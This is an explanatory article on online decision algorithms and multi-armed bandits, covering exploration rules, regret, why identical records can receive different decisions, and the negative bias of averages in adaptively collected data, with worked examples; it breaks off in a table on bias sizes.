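# Adaptive feedback loops in online decision algorithms: how a system's own actions change the data it later learns from

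## How an online decision algorithm learns from its own choices

An online decision algorithm is a program that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and revises how it chooses as the results come in. Websites use such algorithms to pick headlines and advertisements, online shops use them to set prices, and medical researchers use them in some trials to decide which treatment the next patient gets. "Online" here means that the program learns case by case while in use, whereas most machine learning starts from a finished dataset. The standard mathematical model is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and can find out which pays best only by playing them. William R. Thompson posed the problem in 1933, with clinical trials in mind. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave it its modern form,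 as part of a theory of experiments in which the statistician does not fix the samples in advance.

A simple example shows how the parts fit together. A news site has one prominent slot and two articles that could fill it, one about politics and one about sports. This is close to real use. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) treated the choice of articles for Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*.

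### One turn of the loop

When a visitor opens the page, the site records the visitor's location, device and previously read articles. This information is the context, written x. The algorithm then applies its policy, the rule that gives each action (here, showing a particular article) a probability based on the context and what the algorithm has learned so far. In this example, the policy gives politics a probability of 0.7 and sports 0.3. The algorithm draws at random with those probabilities and shows the sports article. In bandit problems, an action is also called an arm, and choosing it is called a pull. The propensity is the probability with which the policy chose the action it took, here 0.3.

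The site then records a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The designers decide what counts as reward, and the algorithm would learn something different if they chose, say, time spent reading.

The algorithm then updates its learner state, which is a summary of the history. The history consists of all contexts, actions and rewards up to a given moment, and an algorithm seldom goes back over the whole of it. On a site that ignores context and chooses between two articles, the learner state needs only four numbers, the showings and clicks for each article. Suppose that after 99 visitors the politics article has 12 clicks in 80 showings and the sports article has 2 clicks in 19. Visitor 100 sees sports and does not click. Sports now has 2 clicks in 20 showings, so its average falls from 10.5 to 10 per cent, while politics stays at 15 per cent. The algorithm computes a policy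 from the new state for visitor 101, and the process repeats. A run is one execution of the whole process from its starting state.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that ran this loop for the news portal MSN, among others. According to the paper, rewards can arrive anywhere from seconds to days after the action. The algorithm may therefore make many further choices before it learns from an earlier one. The service logs the context, action, reward and propensity of each interaction.

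Context also makes the learner state more complicated. Almost no two visitors have the same record, so if a site kept a separate tally for every context, most tallies would stay empty. Li and colleagues instead fitted a linear model for each article to predict the click rate from features of the visitor and the article. The learner state is then the set of quantities that determine the model's weights, and a click by one visitor changes the prediction for everyone who shares some of that visitor's features. On a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, Li and colleagues measured 12.5 per cent more clicks for this method than for a standard bandit algorithm without context.

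### Partial feedback

The site records that visitor 100 did not click on sports, but it never observes whether the same person would have clicked on politics. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, call this partial feedback, or bandit feedback, meaning that the learner observes only the reward of the chosen action. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead keeps "partial feedback" for cases between bandit feedback and seeing the reward of every action, such as a shop that makes a sale at one price and can infer that the customer would also have bought at any lower one.

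Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict from labelled examples, does not have this gap. A program that sorts photographs into dogs and cats trains on pictures that carry the correct label regardless of what the program answers. An engineer can use that label to score the program's answer and the answer any other program would have given to the same picture, whereas a click on one article does not show whether the reader would have clicked on a different one.

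The news site's algorithm also affects the data it learns from. If the policy rarely shows sports, the log will contain little about sports, and the next version of the policy has to learn from that log. In contrast, a good image classifier and a bad one can train on the same photographs, because the collection does not depend on the model. Statisticians call data adaptively collected when what they observe at each step depends on earlier observations. This dependence causes the biased averages and the divergence between runs that make such data hard to use.

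### Three rules for choosing

The obvious rule is the greedy one, which always shows the article with the highest average reward so far. Foster and Rakhlin give an example of how it can fail. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The algorithm tries each arm once and then chooses greedily. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its single trial. Its average is then 0, while the other arm's average stays at 1/2, so the algorithm never tries the better arm again. From then on, it loses 1/4 per round on average compared with always choosing the better arm.

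Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback. If the algorithm saw both rewards in every round, later results would soon outweigh the unlucky first one, and the greedy rule would work. Because it sees only the reward for the action it chose, it needs exploration, which means choosing actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best. The three algorithms below mix the two in different ways. The comparison uses the learner state after visitor 100, when politics has 12 clicks in 80 showings and sports has 2 in 20.

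**Epsilon-greedy** sets aside a small share ε of its decisions for random choice. With probability 1 − ε it picks the arm with the highest average, and with probability ε it picks an arm uniformly at random. The random pick can also land on the leader, so with k arms the probabilities, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) sets them out, are:

P(leading arm) = 1 − ε + ε/k, and P(each other arm) = ε/k

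With two articles and ε = 0.1, visitor 101 sees politics with probability 0.95 and sports with probability 0.05. The algorithm explores without considering how much data it has on each article, so the probability for sports would be the same if sports had been shown 20,000 times instead of 20. It stays at 0.05 until sports takes the lead or someone changes ε.

**UCB1**, where the letters stand for "upper confidence bound", comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It tries each arm once and after that always picks the arm with the highest score, where

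score of arm a = (average reward of a) + √(2 ln t / nₐ)

Here t is the number of decisions so far, nₐ is the number of times the algorithm has pulled arm a, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. For a fixed number of pulls, the chance that the two differ by more than the bonus is at most 2/t⁴, so the true mean is very unlikely to exceed the score. UCB1 therefore treats each arm as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow, a principle researchers call optimism under uncertainty.

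In the example, the bonus is 0.34 for politics and 0.68 for sports. The scores are 0.49 and 0.78, so visitor 101 sees sports, the article with the lower average. If sports keeps getting clicks at about 10 per cent, UCB1 also shows it to roughly the next forty visitors, until its bonus has shrunk enough for politics to have the higher score. Slivkins explains that an arm can have a high score because its average is high or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and that either is a good reason to pull it. An arm's bonus shrinks as nₐ grows and rises slowly with ln t while the arm is not being chosen, so no arm is permanently abandoned. UCB1 uses no random draw, so except in ties, the learner state fully determines its choice, which has a propensity of 1.

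**Thompson sampling**, the method of the 1933 paper, explores by drawing at random from its own uncertainty. For clicks, the usual version describes what the algorithm knows about each article's click rate with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters. Each article starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all click rates as equally likely. A click adds 1 to the first parameter, and a showing without a click adds 1 to the second. For every visitor the algorithm draws one value per article,

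θₐ ~ Beta(1 + clicksₐ, 1 + non-clicksₐ)

and shows the article with the largest θₐ.

Politics now has Beta(13, 69), a fairly narrow curve with its mean near 0.16. Sports has Beta(3, 19), with a mean near 0.14 and a much wider spread. Because of that spread, the draw for sports beats the draw for politics about 36 per cent of the time, so visitor 101 has that chance of seeing sports. This equals the probability that sports is the better article, given the starting assumption and the data. Foster and Rakhlin likewise describe the general rule as picking each arm with the probability that it is the best one. As the algorithm shows the articles to more visitors, the curves narrow and it shows a clearly worse article less often.

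Given the same data, the next visitor has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the sports article under epsilon-greedy, a 100 per cent chance under UCB1 and a 36 per cent chance under Thompson sampling.

### Regret

Exploration costs clicks, and regret is the usual measure of the cost. It is the expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Write μ(a) for the true mean reward of arm a, μ* for the highest of these means, and aₜ for the arm that the algorithm pulls at step t. The regret after T steps is

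R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

If the true click rates are 15 per cent for politics and 10 per cent for sports, each showing of sports adds 0.05 to the regret, and the 20 showings so far add up to one lost click. When context matters, the best article differs from visitor to visitor, so regret is measured against the best policy. A live site cannot compute its own regret because it doesn't know the true click rates. Researchers use regret mainly to compare algorithms in theory and in simulations.

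Theorists care about how fast regret grows. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε of 0.1 shows sports to at least 5 per cent of visitors forever and loses 2,500 clicks per million visitors, so its regret grows linearly. Regret grows more slowly if ε shrinks over time. Slivkins gives a schedule under which it grows no faster than about T^(2/3). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports a faster schedule with logarithmic growth, but the designer must already know a lower limit on the gap between the best arm and the next to set it. UCB1 achieves logarithmic growth without that knowledge. For Thompson sampling, the same survey dates the first proof of logarithmic regret to 2012, almost eighty years after the algorithm appeared.

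These logarithmic bounds hold for a fixed gap between the arms, and they weaken as the gap shrinks. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) gives the rule of thumb that telling two arms apart takes about 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the difference between their means. A gap of five percentage points therefore takes about 400 samples, and a gap of one point takes about 10,000. If the gap can be any size, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(KT) for K arms and T rounds, and UCB1 comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit.

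### Bandit problems and reinforcement learning

The article selection described so far is a bandit problem, in which an action affects its own reward and what the algorithm later knows, but not the next context. Visitor 101 arrives with the same location and reading history whichever article visitor 100 saw. Analysts often also assume a stationary environment, in which the distributions of contexts, and of rewards given context and action, stay the same over time. The two assumptions are separate. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news shift the interests of MSN's readers all at once, which violates stationarity even though no choice by the algorithm caused the shift.

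In reinforcement learning, actions do affect what comes next. Suppose the site picks a series of articles for one reader during a visit. A sports article in the first slot may make the reader want more sports or leave the site, and the algorithm makes its second choice in the resulting situation. Researchers call this situation the "state" in reinforcement learning and the "context" in bandit problems. The state belongs to the world outside the algorithm and is distinct from the learner state. Foster and Rakhlin distinguish the two kinds of algorithm by their aims: a reinforcement learner tries to steer the sequence of states, while a contextual bandit algorithm takes the sequence of contexts as given and tries only to choose well in each.

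When an algorithm's choices steer what a reader does later, it has to work out which earlier action led to an outcome, a task known as credit assignment. For example, if the reader leaves after the fourth article, the cause may be the fourth choice or the first. When each visit consists of a single choice, this difficulty disappears and the reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit.

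## Why the same recorded input can get a different decision later

The news site's algorithm may show politics to one visitor today and sports to another tomorrow, even if both have an identical record of city, phone type and reading history. Although this would be a fault in a program with fixed rules, it is normal in an online decision algorithm because the choice depends on more than the visitor's record.

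### How history enters the decision

Write xₜ for the context at step t, aₜ for the action and rₜ for the reward. The history before step t is

Hₜ₋₁ = (x₁, a₁, r₁, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

The algorithm condenses this history into its learner state, sₜ₋₁, and draws the action from its policy:

aₜ ~ π( · | xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

The context and the learner's state together determine the probability of each action, and the action taken also depends on a random draw. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, distinguish a decision rule, which permanently maps each context to one decision, from a policy, which takes account of all earlier contexts, decisions and results. A policy can therefore map the same context to different decisions at different times.

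Much of the history usually concerns other people. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, write the policy in the form above for trials of health apps. Their main example is Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Up to twice a day for ten weeks, an algorithm decides whether to send each participant a message, and a Bluetooth toothbrush reports how the person then brushed. Algorithms in such trials often pool the data of all participants because one person's results are few and noisy. Whether a participant gets a message tonight can then depend on how other participants brushed last week, which the participant's own record doesn't show.

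### The same record with three different probabilities

Suppose Thompson sampling has shown each of two new articles, A and B, to one visitor. The prior for each click rate was Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, as in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011). A got a click and B did not, so the distribution is now Beta(2, 1) for A's click rate and Beta(1, 2) for B's.

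Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give the density of a Beta(α, β) distribution as

f(θ) = Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α) Γ(β)) · θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1)

where Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for a whole number n. For A this comes to 2θ, a straight line that rises from 0 to 2. For B it comes to 2(1 − θ), the same line falling.

Visitor 3 sees A if the value drawn for A is the larger of the two. If that value is a, the chance that the value for B lies below it is

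∫₀ᵃ 2(1 − b) db = 2a − a²

Averaging this over all possible values of a, weighted by A's density, gives the probability that visitor 3 sees A:

P(A) = ∫₀¹ 2a · (2a − a²) da = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

If B got the click and A did not, the two distributions swap places and the probability of choosing A is 1/6. If the algorithm has no history, the probability is 1/2. Visitor 3's record is the same in all three cases, so someone who saw only that record could not tell which probability applied. Even two equally good articles could produce any of these histories by chance.

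The decision depends on history even without a random draw. UCB1, for example, makes no draw. If articles A and B have each been shown once, their bonuses are equal, so UCB1 will always choose the one that got the click.

A single result has less effect as data accumulate, but it can still matter after 100 visitors. In the earlier example with politics and sports, visitor 100 saw sports and did not click, so visitor 101 had a 36 per cent chance of seeing sports. If visitor 100 had clicked, the chance would have been 57 per cent.

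### A different action or a different reward

Two people with the same record can get different outcomes because the algorithm treated them differently, or because the same treatment led to different results. The second is common when rewards involve chance. If politics has a true click rate of 15 per cent, then among pairs of visitors who both see it, 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5 per cent will contain one visitor who clicks and one who doesn't. Similarly, a patient who didn't recover may have a complaint about the allocation if someone with the same record was cured by a different drug, but not if both got the same drug.

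The same recorded input can lead to a different outcome later because the learner state changed, the random draw came out differently, the environment changed, the record is incomplete or someone altered it, or the computation does not repeat exactly. Only the change in learner state is the feedback loop itself. The other causes also occur in systems that never learn, but in a system that learns, each can change an action or reward that later becomes training data.

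### Changes in what the algorithm has learned

The Microsoft service described by Agarwal and colleagues deployed a new model on the MSN portal every five minutes. A reader who reloaded the page after six minutes could therefore get a decision from a different policy, even if the recorded input was the same. The service also waited ten minutes for a possible click before it passed an event to the learner, so no click could affect the policy sooner than that. At 1,000 requests per second, each model made about 300,000 decisions before the next one replaced it. In such a system, the policy changes only when a new model is deployed, so two readers a few seconds apart usually get the same policy.

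This is a loop because the algorithm's own choices helped produce the data behind each new model. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) points out that a single observation in such a system both updates the learner and, through the updated learner, changes which data arrive later. Rege therefore treats two appearances of the same content, at different times and under different learner states, as causally distinct. For example, the tenth reader with a given record is a different case from the first.

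### The random draw

Two readers can also get different articles from the same model. MSN ran epsilon-greedy with ε at 33 per cent, meaning it picked an article at random 33 per cent of the time. If editors supplied 20 candidate articles, the leading one would be chosen with a probability of 0.67 + 0.33/20, or about 0.69, and each of the others with a probability of less than 0.02. Two readers with identical records would then get different top articles about 52 per cent of the time.

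A random draw can lead a system to make different decisions on the same input, even if it has learned nothing in between. In December 2025 the grocery delivery company Instacart ended a program that showed some shoppers different prices for the same item, even when they ordered from the same store at the same time, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). A study of nearly 200 shoppers in four US cities, by Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, had found that three quarters of the grocery items were shown at more than one price. Good Morning America reported that the company described the program as "limited, short-term, and randomized tests". If that description is accurate, random assignment to a test price is enough to explain why two shoppers paid different amounts, regardless of who they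 were or what they had bought before.

In a learning system, the draw for one visitor affects the probabilities for the next. When visitor 3 arrives, A has one click and B has none. If the draw selects A and the visitor clicks, visitor 4 sees A with probability 0.9. If the draw selects B and the visitor clicks, that probability is 0.7. The probabilities differ because the algorithm learns about a different article in each case, even though the visitor clicks in both.

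### Changes in the environment

The algorithm may also make the same choice and get a different result because conditions have changed. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022), in *On the Factory Floor*, describe the model that predicts clicks on Google's search advertisements. It might estimate a click rate of 15.3 per cent for one shop's advertisement on the query "yarn for sale". They stress that this rate, unlike the content of a photograph, is not fixed, so they train the model continuously. The pace of change depends on the product. According to Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, current trends may matter less when a system recommends apps to install than when it recommends content or advertisements.

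A change in the environment can also change the action. If yesterday's leading article has left the site, even an unchanged policy has to choose something else. Whether this counts as a different context depends on what the site records. Agarwal and colleagues logged features of both the candidate articles and the reader, which makes the change visible, but a log that described only the reader would show two identical inputs. In other cases, the action changes because the learner has updated on the new click rates. The section "When the world responds to the system's actions" covers environments that change because of what the system does.

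### Incomplete or altered records

Sometimes two records match even though the algorithm received different inputs. This can happen when the log stores a reference to a database entry that another program later updates. Suppose a reader had opened no sports articles when the algorithm showed her politics, and she then opened three. Her record now shows three sports articles. So does the record of another reader, who had already opened three when the algorithm showed him sports. The algorithm appears to have made different decisions from the same input, although it received a count of zero for the first reader and three for the second.

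The recorded action can be wrong too. MSN's editors sometimes locked a breaking story into the top slot, which overrode the algorithm's choice. Agarwal and colleagues warn that typical systems log only the override. The log then pairs the overriding action with the propensity of the action the algorithm chose.

Such errors also distort what the algorithm learns. In an experiment on MSN data, Agarwal and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the logged actions in this way and trained a policy on the result. The policy's estimated performance on the faulty training data was 3 times its estimated performance on correct test data. Resetting the browsing history in 20 per cent of the training records inflated the estimate by a factor of 1.2. With correct data, the two estimates agreed to within 5 per cent.

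For readers who had not logged in, MSN knew only their location, so many people in one city shared the same record. The algorithm had no data on their individual tastes and could not use them to choose articles. Those tastes still affected the rewards, because two readers with the same record could respond in opposite ways to the same article.

### Computation that does not repeat exactly

Computers round most numbers they store, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also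 gives a sum that rounds back to 1.

Large neural networks add up millions of such numbers on graphics processors, and the order of addition depends on the batch size, which is how many requests the processor handles together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies variation in batch size as the main reason a language model can answer the same prompt differently. Other users' traffic can therefore change the answer someone gets, even if the model has learned nothing in the meantime.

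Yuan and colleagues ran language models on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The models always picked the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word), so no token was chosen at random. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test still varied across the combinations, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Its accuracy did not vary in the more precise 32-bit format.

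For a system that makes one choice at a time, the rate of changed choices matters more than the effect on a long text. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 choices that a small language model made twice, once with each sequence processed alone and once in a batch of 32. In a 16-bit format, 62 choices (0.19 per cent) changed, all of them near-ties between the two best options. No choices changed when the run was repeated with the same batch, or when the batch changed in the 32-bit format, which uses about twice the memory and computation. A decision algorithm that scores its options with a large network has the same weakness, but changes should also be rare and confined to near-ties.

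Training produces much larger differences than prediction does. Anil and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design on the same data, and the two models' click predictions differed by as much as 20 per cent on average, relative to their mean. For example, one model might predict a click rate of 9 per cent for an advertisement and the other 11 per cent. The two models can be equally accurate overall, so the usual quality checks do not reveal the difference. The causes include random starting weights and the unpredictable timing of training spread over many machines. Fixing the starting weights did not solve the problem, but replacing a function with a sharp corner inside the network with a smooth one helped. Together with other work, this change reduced the typical difference from 17 per cent to below 10.

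Shamir and Lin give the example of someone who searches for jobs, sees two attractive results and opens one. When the person later repeats the search to find the other, the system returns a different list. If people's responses to each list then become training data, as they do in Google's advertising system, two models that began with small, accidental numerical differences learn from different examples and move further apart.

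### What freezing the model gives up

Engineers can remove two of these causes. Stopping all updates keeps the learner state constant. Fixing the seed, the starting number from which a program computes its "random" numbers, also keeps the draw constant, but only if the program resets the seed for every request. If the program sets the seed only once, at startup, the whole sequence of draws is repeatable, but the third and thirtieth visitors still get different numbers from it. The Microsoft service instead seeds each draw with the event's own key, so each event gets a new draw that engineers can repeat later.

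If the model is frozen and the seed is fixed in this way, the same context leads to the same action as long as the available actions, the records and the arithmetic also stay the same. The reward for that action can still differ. The section "Reconstructing a past decision and finding why it changed" describes tests that separate the remaining causes of a changed decision.

Because the frozen model shows every visitor with a given record the same article, exploration for that record stops, and the log gains no data on how such visitors respond to the other article. The model also goes out of date. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it on the next two days without updating it. On the second day its click rate was 73 per cent of that achieved by a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day only 46 per cent. News is an extreme case, and a model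 in a slower-changing field would stay useful for longer.

Gupta and Kamble prove that requiring consistency from the first decision leads to even larger losses. In their example, a bank enters a new market knowing only each applicant's age, not whether young or old applicants default more often. The first applicant is 18, and the bank has to pick a loan amount before it has any data. A large loan is a mistake if the young default more, and a small one if they default less. If the bank must give every later 18-year-old the same amount, it repeats that mistake forever in at least one of the two possible worlds. The expected loss per applicant never shrinks to zero, so regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The result holds whenever the bank considers at least two possible worlds and each has its own single best rule.

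A bank that learns first and then freezes its decision rule avoids this result, but it will have treated early and late applicants differently. Gupta and Kamble propose a one-sided standard that permits some of that difference. Decisions for a given kind of applicant may become more generous over time but never less generous. Their algorithm lends a small, equal amount to everyone until it has learned who repays, then raises the amount where the evidence supports it. The method's regret can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. If the first loans are very small, few people default and the bank learns little, but larger first loans commit it to lending at least that much to people who will not repay. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) also rejects equal treatment across all times as too strict for a system that has to learn, and compares each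 decision only with those made at the same time or earlier.

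## How selective observation biases the averages

Even if a news site's readers never change their tastes and its log contains no errors, an article's average click rate in the log will tend, over many runs, to be lower than its true click rate. If the article happens to get fewer clicks at first than its true rate would predict, the algorithm shows it less, so there is less new data to correct the low average. If it happens to get more, the algorithm shows it more, and later, more typical results pull the average back down.

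### The smallest case

Three pulls are enough to produce the effect. Arms A and B each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The algorithm pulls each arm once, then pulls the arm with the higher result once more. If the results are equal, it tosses a fair coin. The four combinations of first results are equally likely:

| First result of A | First result of B | Third pull | Expected final average of A |
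|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A or B, by coin toss | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | A or B, by coin toss | 0.125 |

In the top row, A's average stays at 1 if the coin picks B. If the coin picks A, the new result is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so A's average becomes 1 or 0.5, with an expected value of 0.75. The table's value, 0.875, is halfway between 1 and 0.75. The bottom row works the same way from a first result of 0.

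The four values average 0.4375, which is 0.0625 below the true mean of 0.5. Arm B has the same bias because the two arms are interchangeable.

On average, A's average falls by 0.1875 by the end if A starts with a 1, but rises by only 0.0625 if A starts with a 0. If the algorithm always pulled A a second time, both changes would be 0.25 and the bias would disappear.

### A formula for the bias

The individual rewards are not biased. The algorithm picks an arm before it sees the reward, so every pull of A adds 1/2 to A's expected total, regardless of what happened earlier. In general, let μ be an arm's true mean, N its number of pulls, S its total reward and M = S/N its average. Then

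E[S] = μ · E[N]

Since S = N · M, it follows that E[N · M] = μ · E[N]. The covariance of N and M, which is positive when runs with more pulls tend to have higher averages, is therefore

Cov(N, M) = E[N · M] − E[N] · E[M] = E[N] · (μ − E[M])

Rearranging gives the bias:

E[M] − μ = −Cov(N, M) / E[N]

In the example, A gets the third pull half the time, so E[N] = 1.5. A's expected total reward is 1.25, 1.5, 0 and 0.25 in the four rows, which averages 0.75. The covariance is therefore 0.75 − 1.5 × 0.4375 = 0.09375, and the bias is −0.09375 / 1.5 = −0.0625, as before.

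Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove this formula even for experiments whose length depends on the data. They credit Bowden and Trippa (2017) with a similar formula for experiments of fixed length.

The formula also shows that the bias comes from how the runs are weighted. If an analyst had the logs of many independent runs, dividing A's total reward by its total pulls would give 0.75/1.5 = 0.5, the correct answer. Averaging the runs' separate averages gives 0.4375, because a run with one pull of A counts as much as a run with two. A live site usually has only one run, so it cannot pool its data this way.

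### Which algorithms underestimate their arms

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that every arm's observed average is, in expectation, at or below its true mean if the algorithm meets two conditions. The first, which they call "Exploit", is that if the algorithm would choose an arm at some average, it would also choose it at a higher one, given the same number of pulls, the same data on the other arms and the same random draw. The second is that when the algorithm does not choose an arm, that arm's results do not affect which of the others it chooses. With only two arms, the first condition is enough.

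The greedy rule, epsilon-greedy and a relative of UCB1 called lil' UCB meet both conditions, and Nie and colleagues extend the result to Thompson sampling. The bias is zero only if an arm's number of pulls does not depend on its own rewards.

Nie and colleagues also work out the three-pull example for any pair of means, with ties going to arm 1:

bias of arm 1 = −½ · μ₁ · (1 − μ₁) · μ₂

Arm 1 misses the third pull only if it starts with a 0 and arm 2 starts with a 1, which has probability (1 − μ₁) · μ₂. In that case its average stays at 0, whereas a second pull would have raised it to μ₁/2 in expectation. An arm's bias therefore depends on the other arm. If arm 2 almost never yields a 1, arm 1 nearly always gets the third pull and its average is almost unbiased.

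In longer simulations, each of four algorithms ran 10,000 times on five arms with normally distributed rewards. After 100 pulls, at least three of the five averages were too low in 59 to 74 per cent of runs, depending on the algorithm. Without bias, the figure would be about 50 per cent. The bias is a tendency across runs, so a single log can easily contain averages that are too high.

More data helps correct an arm's average only if the algorithm keeps pulling that arm. With two arms whose true means were 1 and 0.75, the greedy rule, which can abandon an arm for good, had a bias of −0.32 after 16 pulls and still −0.20 after 1,000. Epsilon-greedy's bias was close to zero in long runs.

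### Stopping early and reporting the winner

These results apply when the analyst fixes the arm and the experiment length in advance. In practice, people often want to know about the arm that won. In the three-pull example, the higher of the two final averages is 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 in expectation in the four rows, or 0.6875 overall. That is too high by 0.1875, even though each arm's average is too low by 0.0625 in expectation. The two biases can have opposite signs because the winner differs from run to run.

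Shin and colleagues distinguish three choices that can bias an arm's average reward when they depend on the data: which arm the algorithm pulls, when the experiment stops and which arm the analyst reports. They call a rule optimistic if a higher reward from an arm leads to more pulls of that arm, an earlier stop or a greater chance that the analyst reports it. Optimistic pulling makes averages too low if the stopping time and the reported arm do not depend on the data. Optimistic stopping and optimistic reporting each make averages too high if the other two choices do not depend on the data.

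For example, suppose an experimenter alternates between A and B and stops at the first reward of 1 from A. A's average is then 1/N, where N is its number of pulls. If A's true mean is 0.5, the expected average is ln 2, or about 0.69. Longer experiments end with lower averages here, so the covariance is negative and the same formula gives a positive bias.

When an experiment combines these rules, the bias can go either way. Shin and colleagues prove that lil' UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm, always overestimates the arm it reports. It stops once it has pulled one arm far more often than all the others together. In their simulations, the overestimate was larger when the arms were further apart, because the algorithm stopped sooner, with less data. They call the title of the paper by Nie and colleagues misleading for practitioners, who might take a winner's average as a cautious estimate.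 A company that launches the winning version of a page may get fewer clicks than it expected from the experiment.

Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider a company that tests several prototypes and accepts one as soon as its average revenue crosses an upper limit. Over all possible outcomes, this stopping rule makes each prototype's average too high. Among the tests that end in rejection, however, the average is too low, so the rejected prototypes are on the whole better than their recorded averages. An analyst who considered only the overall bias might wrongly conclude that they are even worse than they look.

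### How slowly the bias shrinks

An arm's average can stay wrong even if its expected number of pulls grows without limit. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives an example in which rewards follow a standard normal distribution, so the true mean is 0. The algorithm pulls arm 1 once, then switches to arm 2 forever if the result is more than a chosen distance from 0, and otherwise stays with arm 1. With a distance of 1.96, it switches in 5 per cent of runs. In those runs, arm 1's average stays at its first result, more than 1.96 from the true mean. Arm 1's expected number of pulls still grows without limit because the algorithm keeps pulling it in the other 95 per cent. The average is guaranteed to approach the true mean only if the number of pulls keeps growing in practically every run.

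UCB1 does keep returning to every arm, so its averages approach the true means. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, work out how much bias remains along the way. They study index algorithms, which, like UCB1, pull the arm with the highest score. UCB1 and its close relatives use

score = average + f(t) / √n

where n is the arm's number of pulls and f(t) controls how strongly the algorithm favours arms with little data. For UCB1, f(t) = √(2 ln t).

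The size of the bias depends on what Wang and colleagues call the effective exploration rate. If I is the score and x the average, the rate is

Γ = −2 · n^(3/2) · (∂I/∂n) / (∂I/∂x)

The higher the rate Γ, the less an arm's luck affects its number of pulls. Suppose luck raises an arm's average by 1/√n, a typical size for a chance error. The arm's score rises, so the algorithm pulls it more until the shrinking bonus cancels the rise. The number of pulls increases by a fraction of roughly 2/Γ, so a higher rate weakens the covariance between averages and pulls that causes the bias. For the scores above, ∂I/∂x = 1 and ∂I/∂n = −f(t)/(2n^(3/2)), so Γ is f(t).

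To compare arms with different amounts of data, Wang and colleagues use the Z-statistic, Z = √N · (M − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. It expresses the error of an average in standard errors, the usual unit for chance error. With ordinary data, its expected value is 0. After a large number T of decisions by one of these algorithms, it is approximately

E[Z] ≈ −c · σ / f(T)

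where c = 1 for an inferior arm and c = 1 − 1/m for each of m arms that tie for best. If one arm is uniquely best, m = 1 and c = 0, so its bias is of a smaller order. The bias of the average itself, divided by the usual standard error, is about twice E[Z]. The factor √N in Z gives less weight to runs in which the arm got few pulls, and those are the runs with the lowest averages.

Under UCB1, f(T) grows only as fast as √(ln T), from about 3.7 after 1,000 decisions to 5.3 after a million. A thousand times as much data therefore reduces the standardized bias by only 29 per cent. Halving the standardized bias from its level after 1,000 decisions would take a trillion decisions in total.

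Chen and Lu (2025), in *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data*, had conjectured this slow rate for two identical arms. They simulated 100,000 runs of UCB1 with 100,000 decisions each, and the averages still deviated visibly from the distribution that standard theory predicts. For this case, with a reward standard deviation of 1, their formula and the 2026 formula both give a bias of about 0.21 standard errors.

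### Inferior, tied and uniquely best arms

Wang and colleagues also compare the bias with the standard error (SE) that an analyst would calculate from the arm's own number of pulls:

| Arm | Approximate number of pulls | Size of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior by a gap of Δ | f(T)² / Δ² | proportional to SE² |
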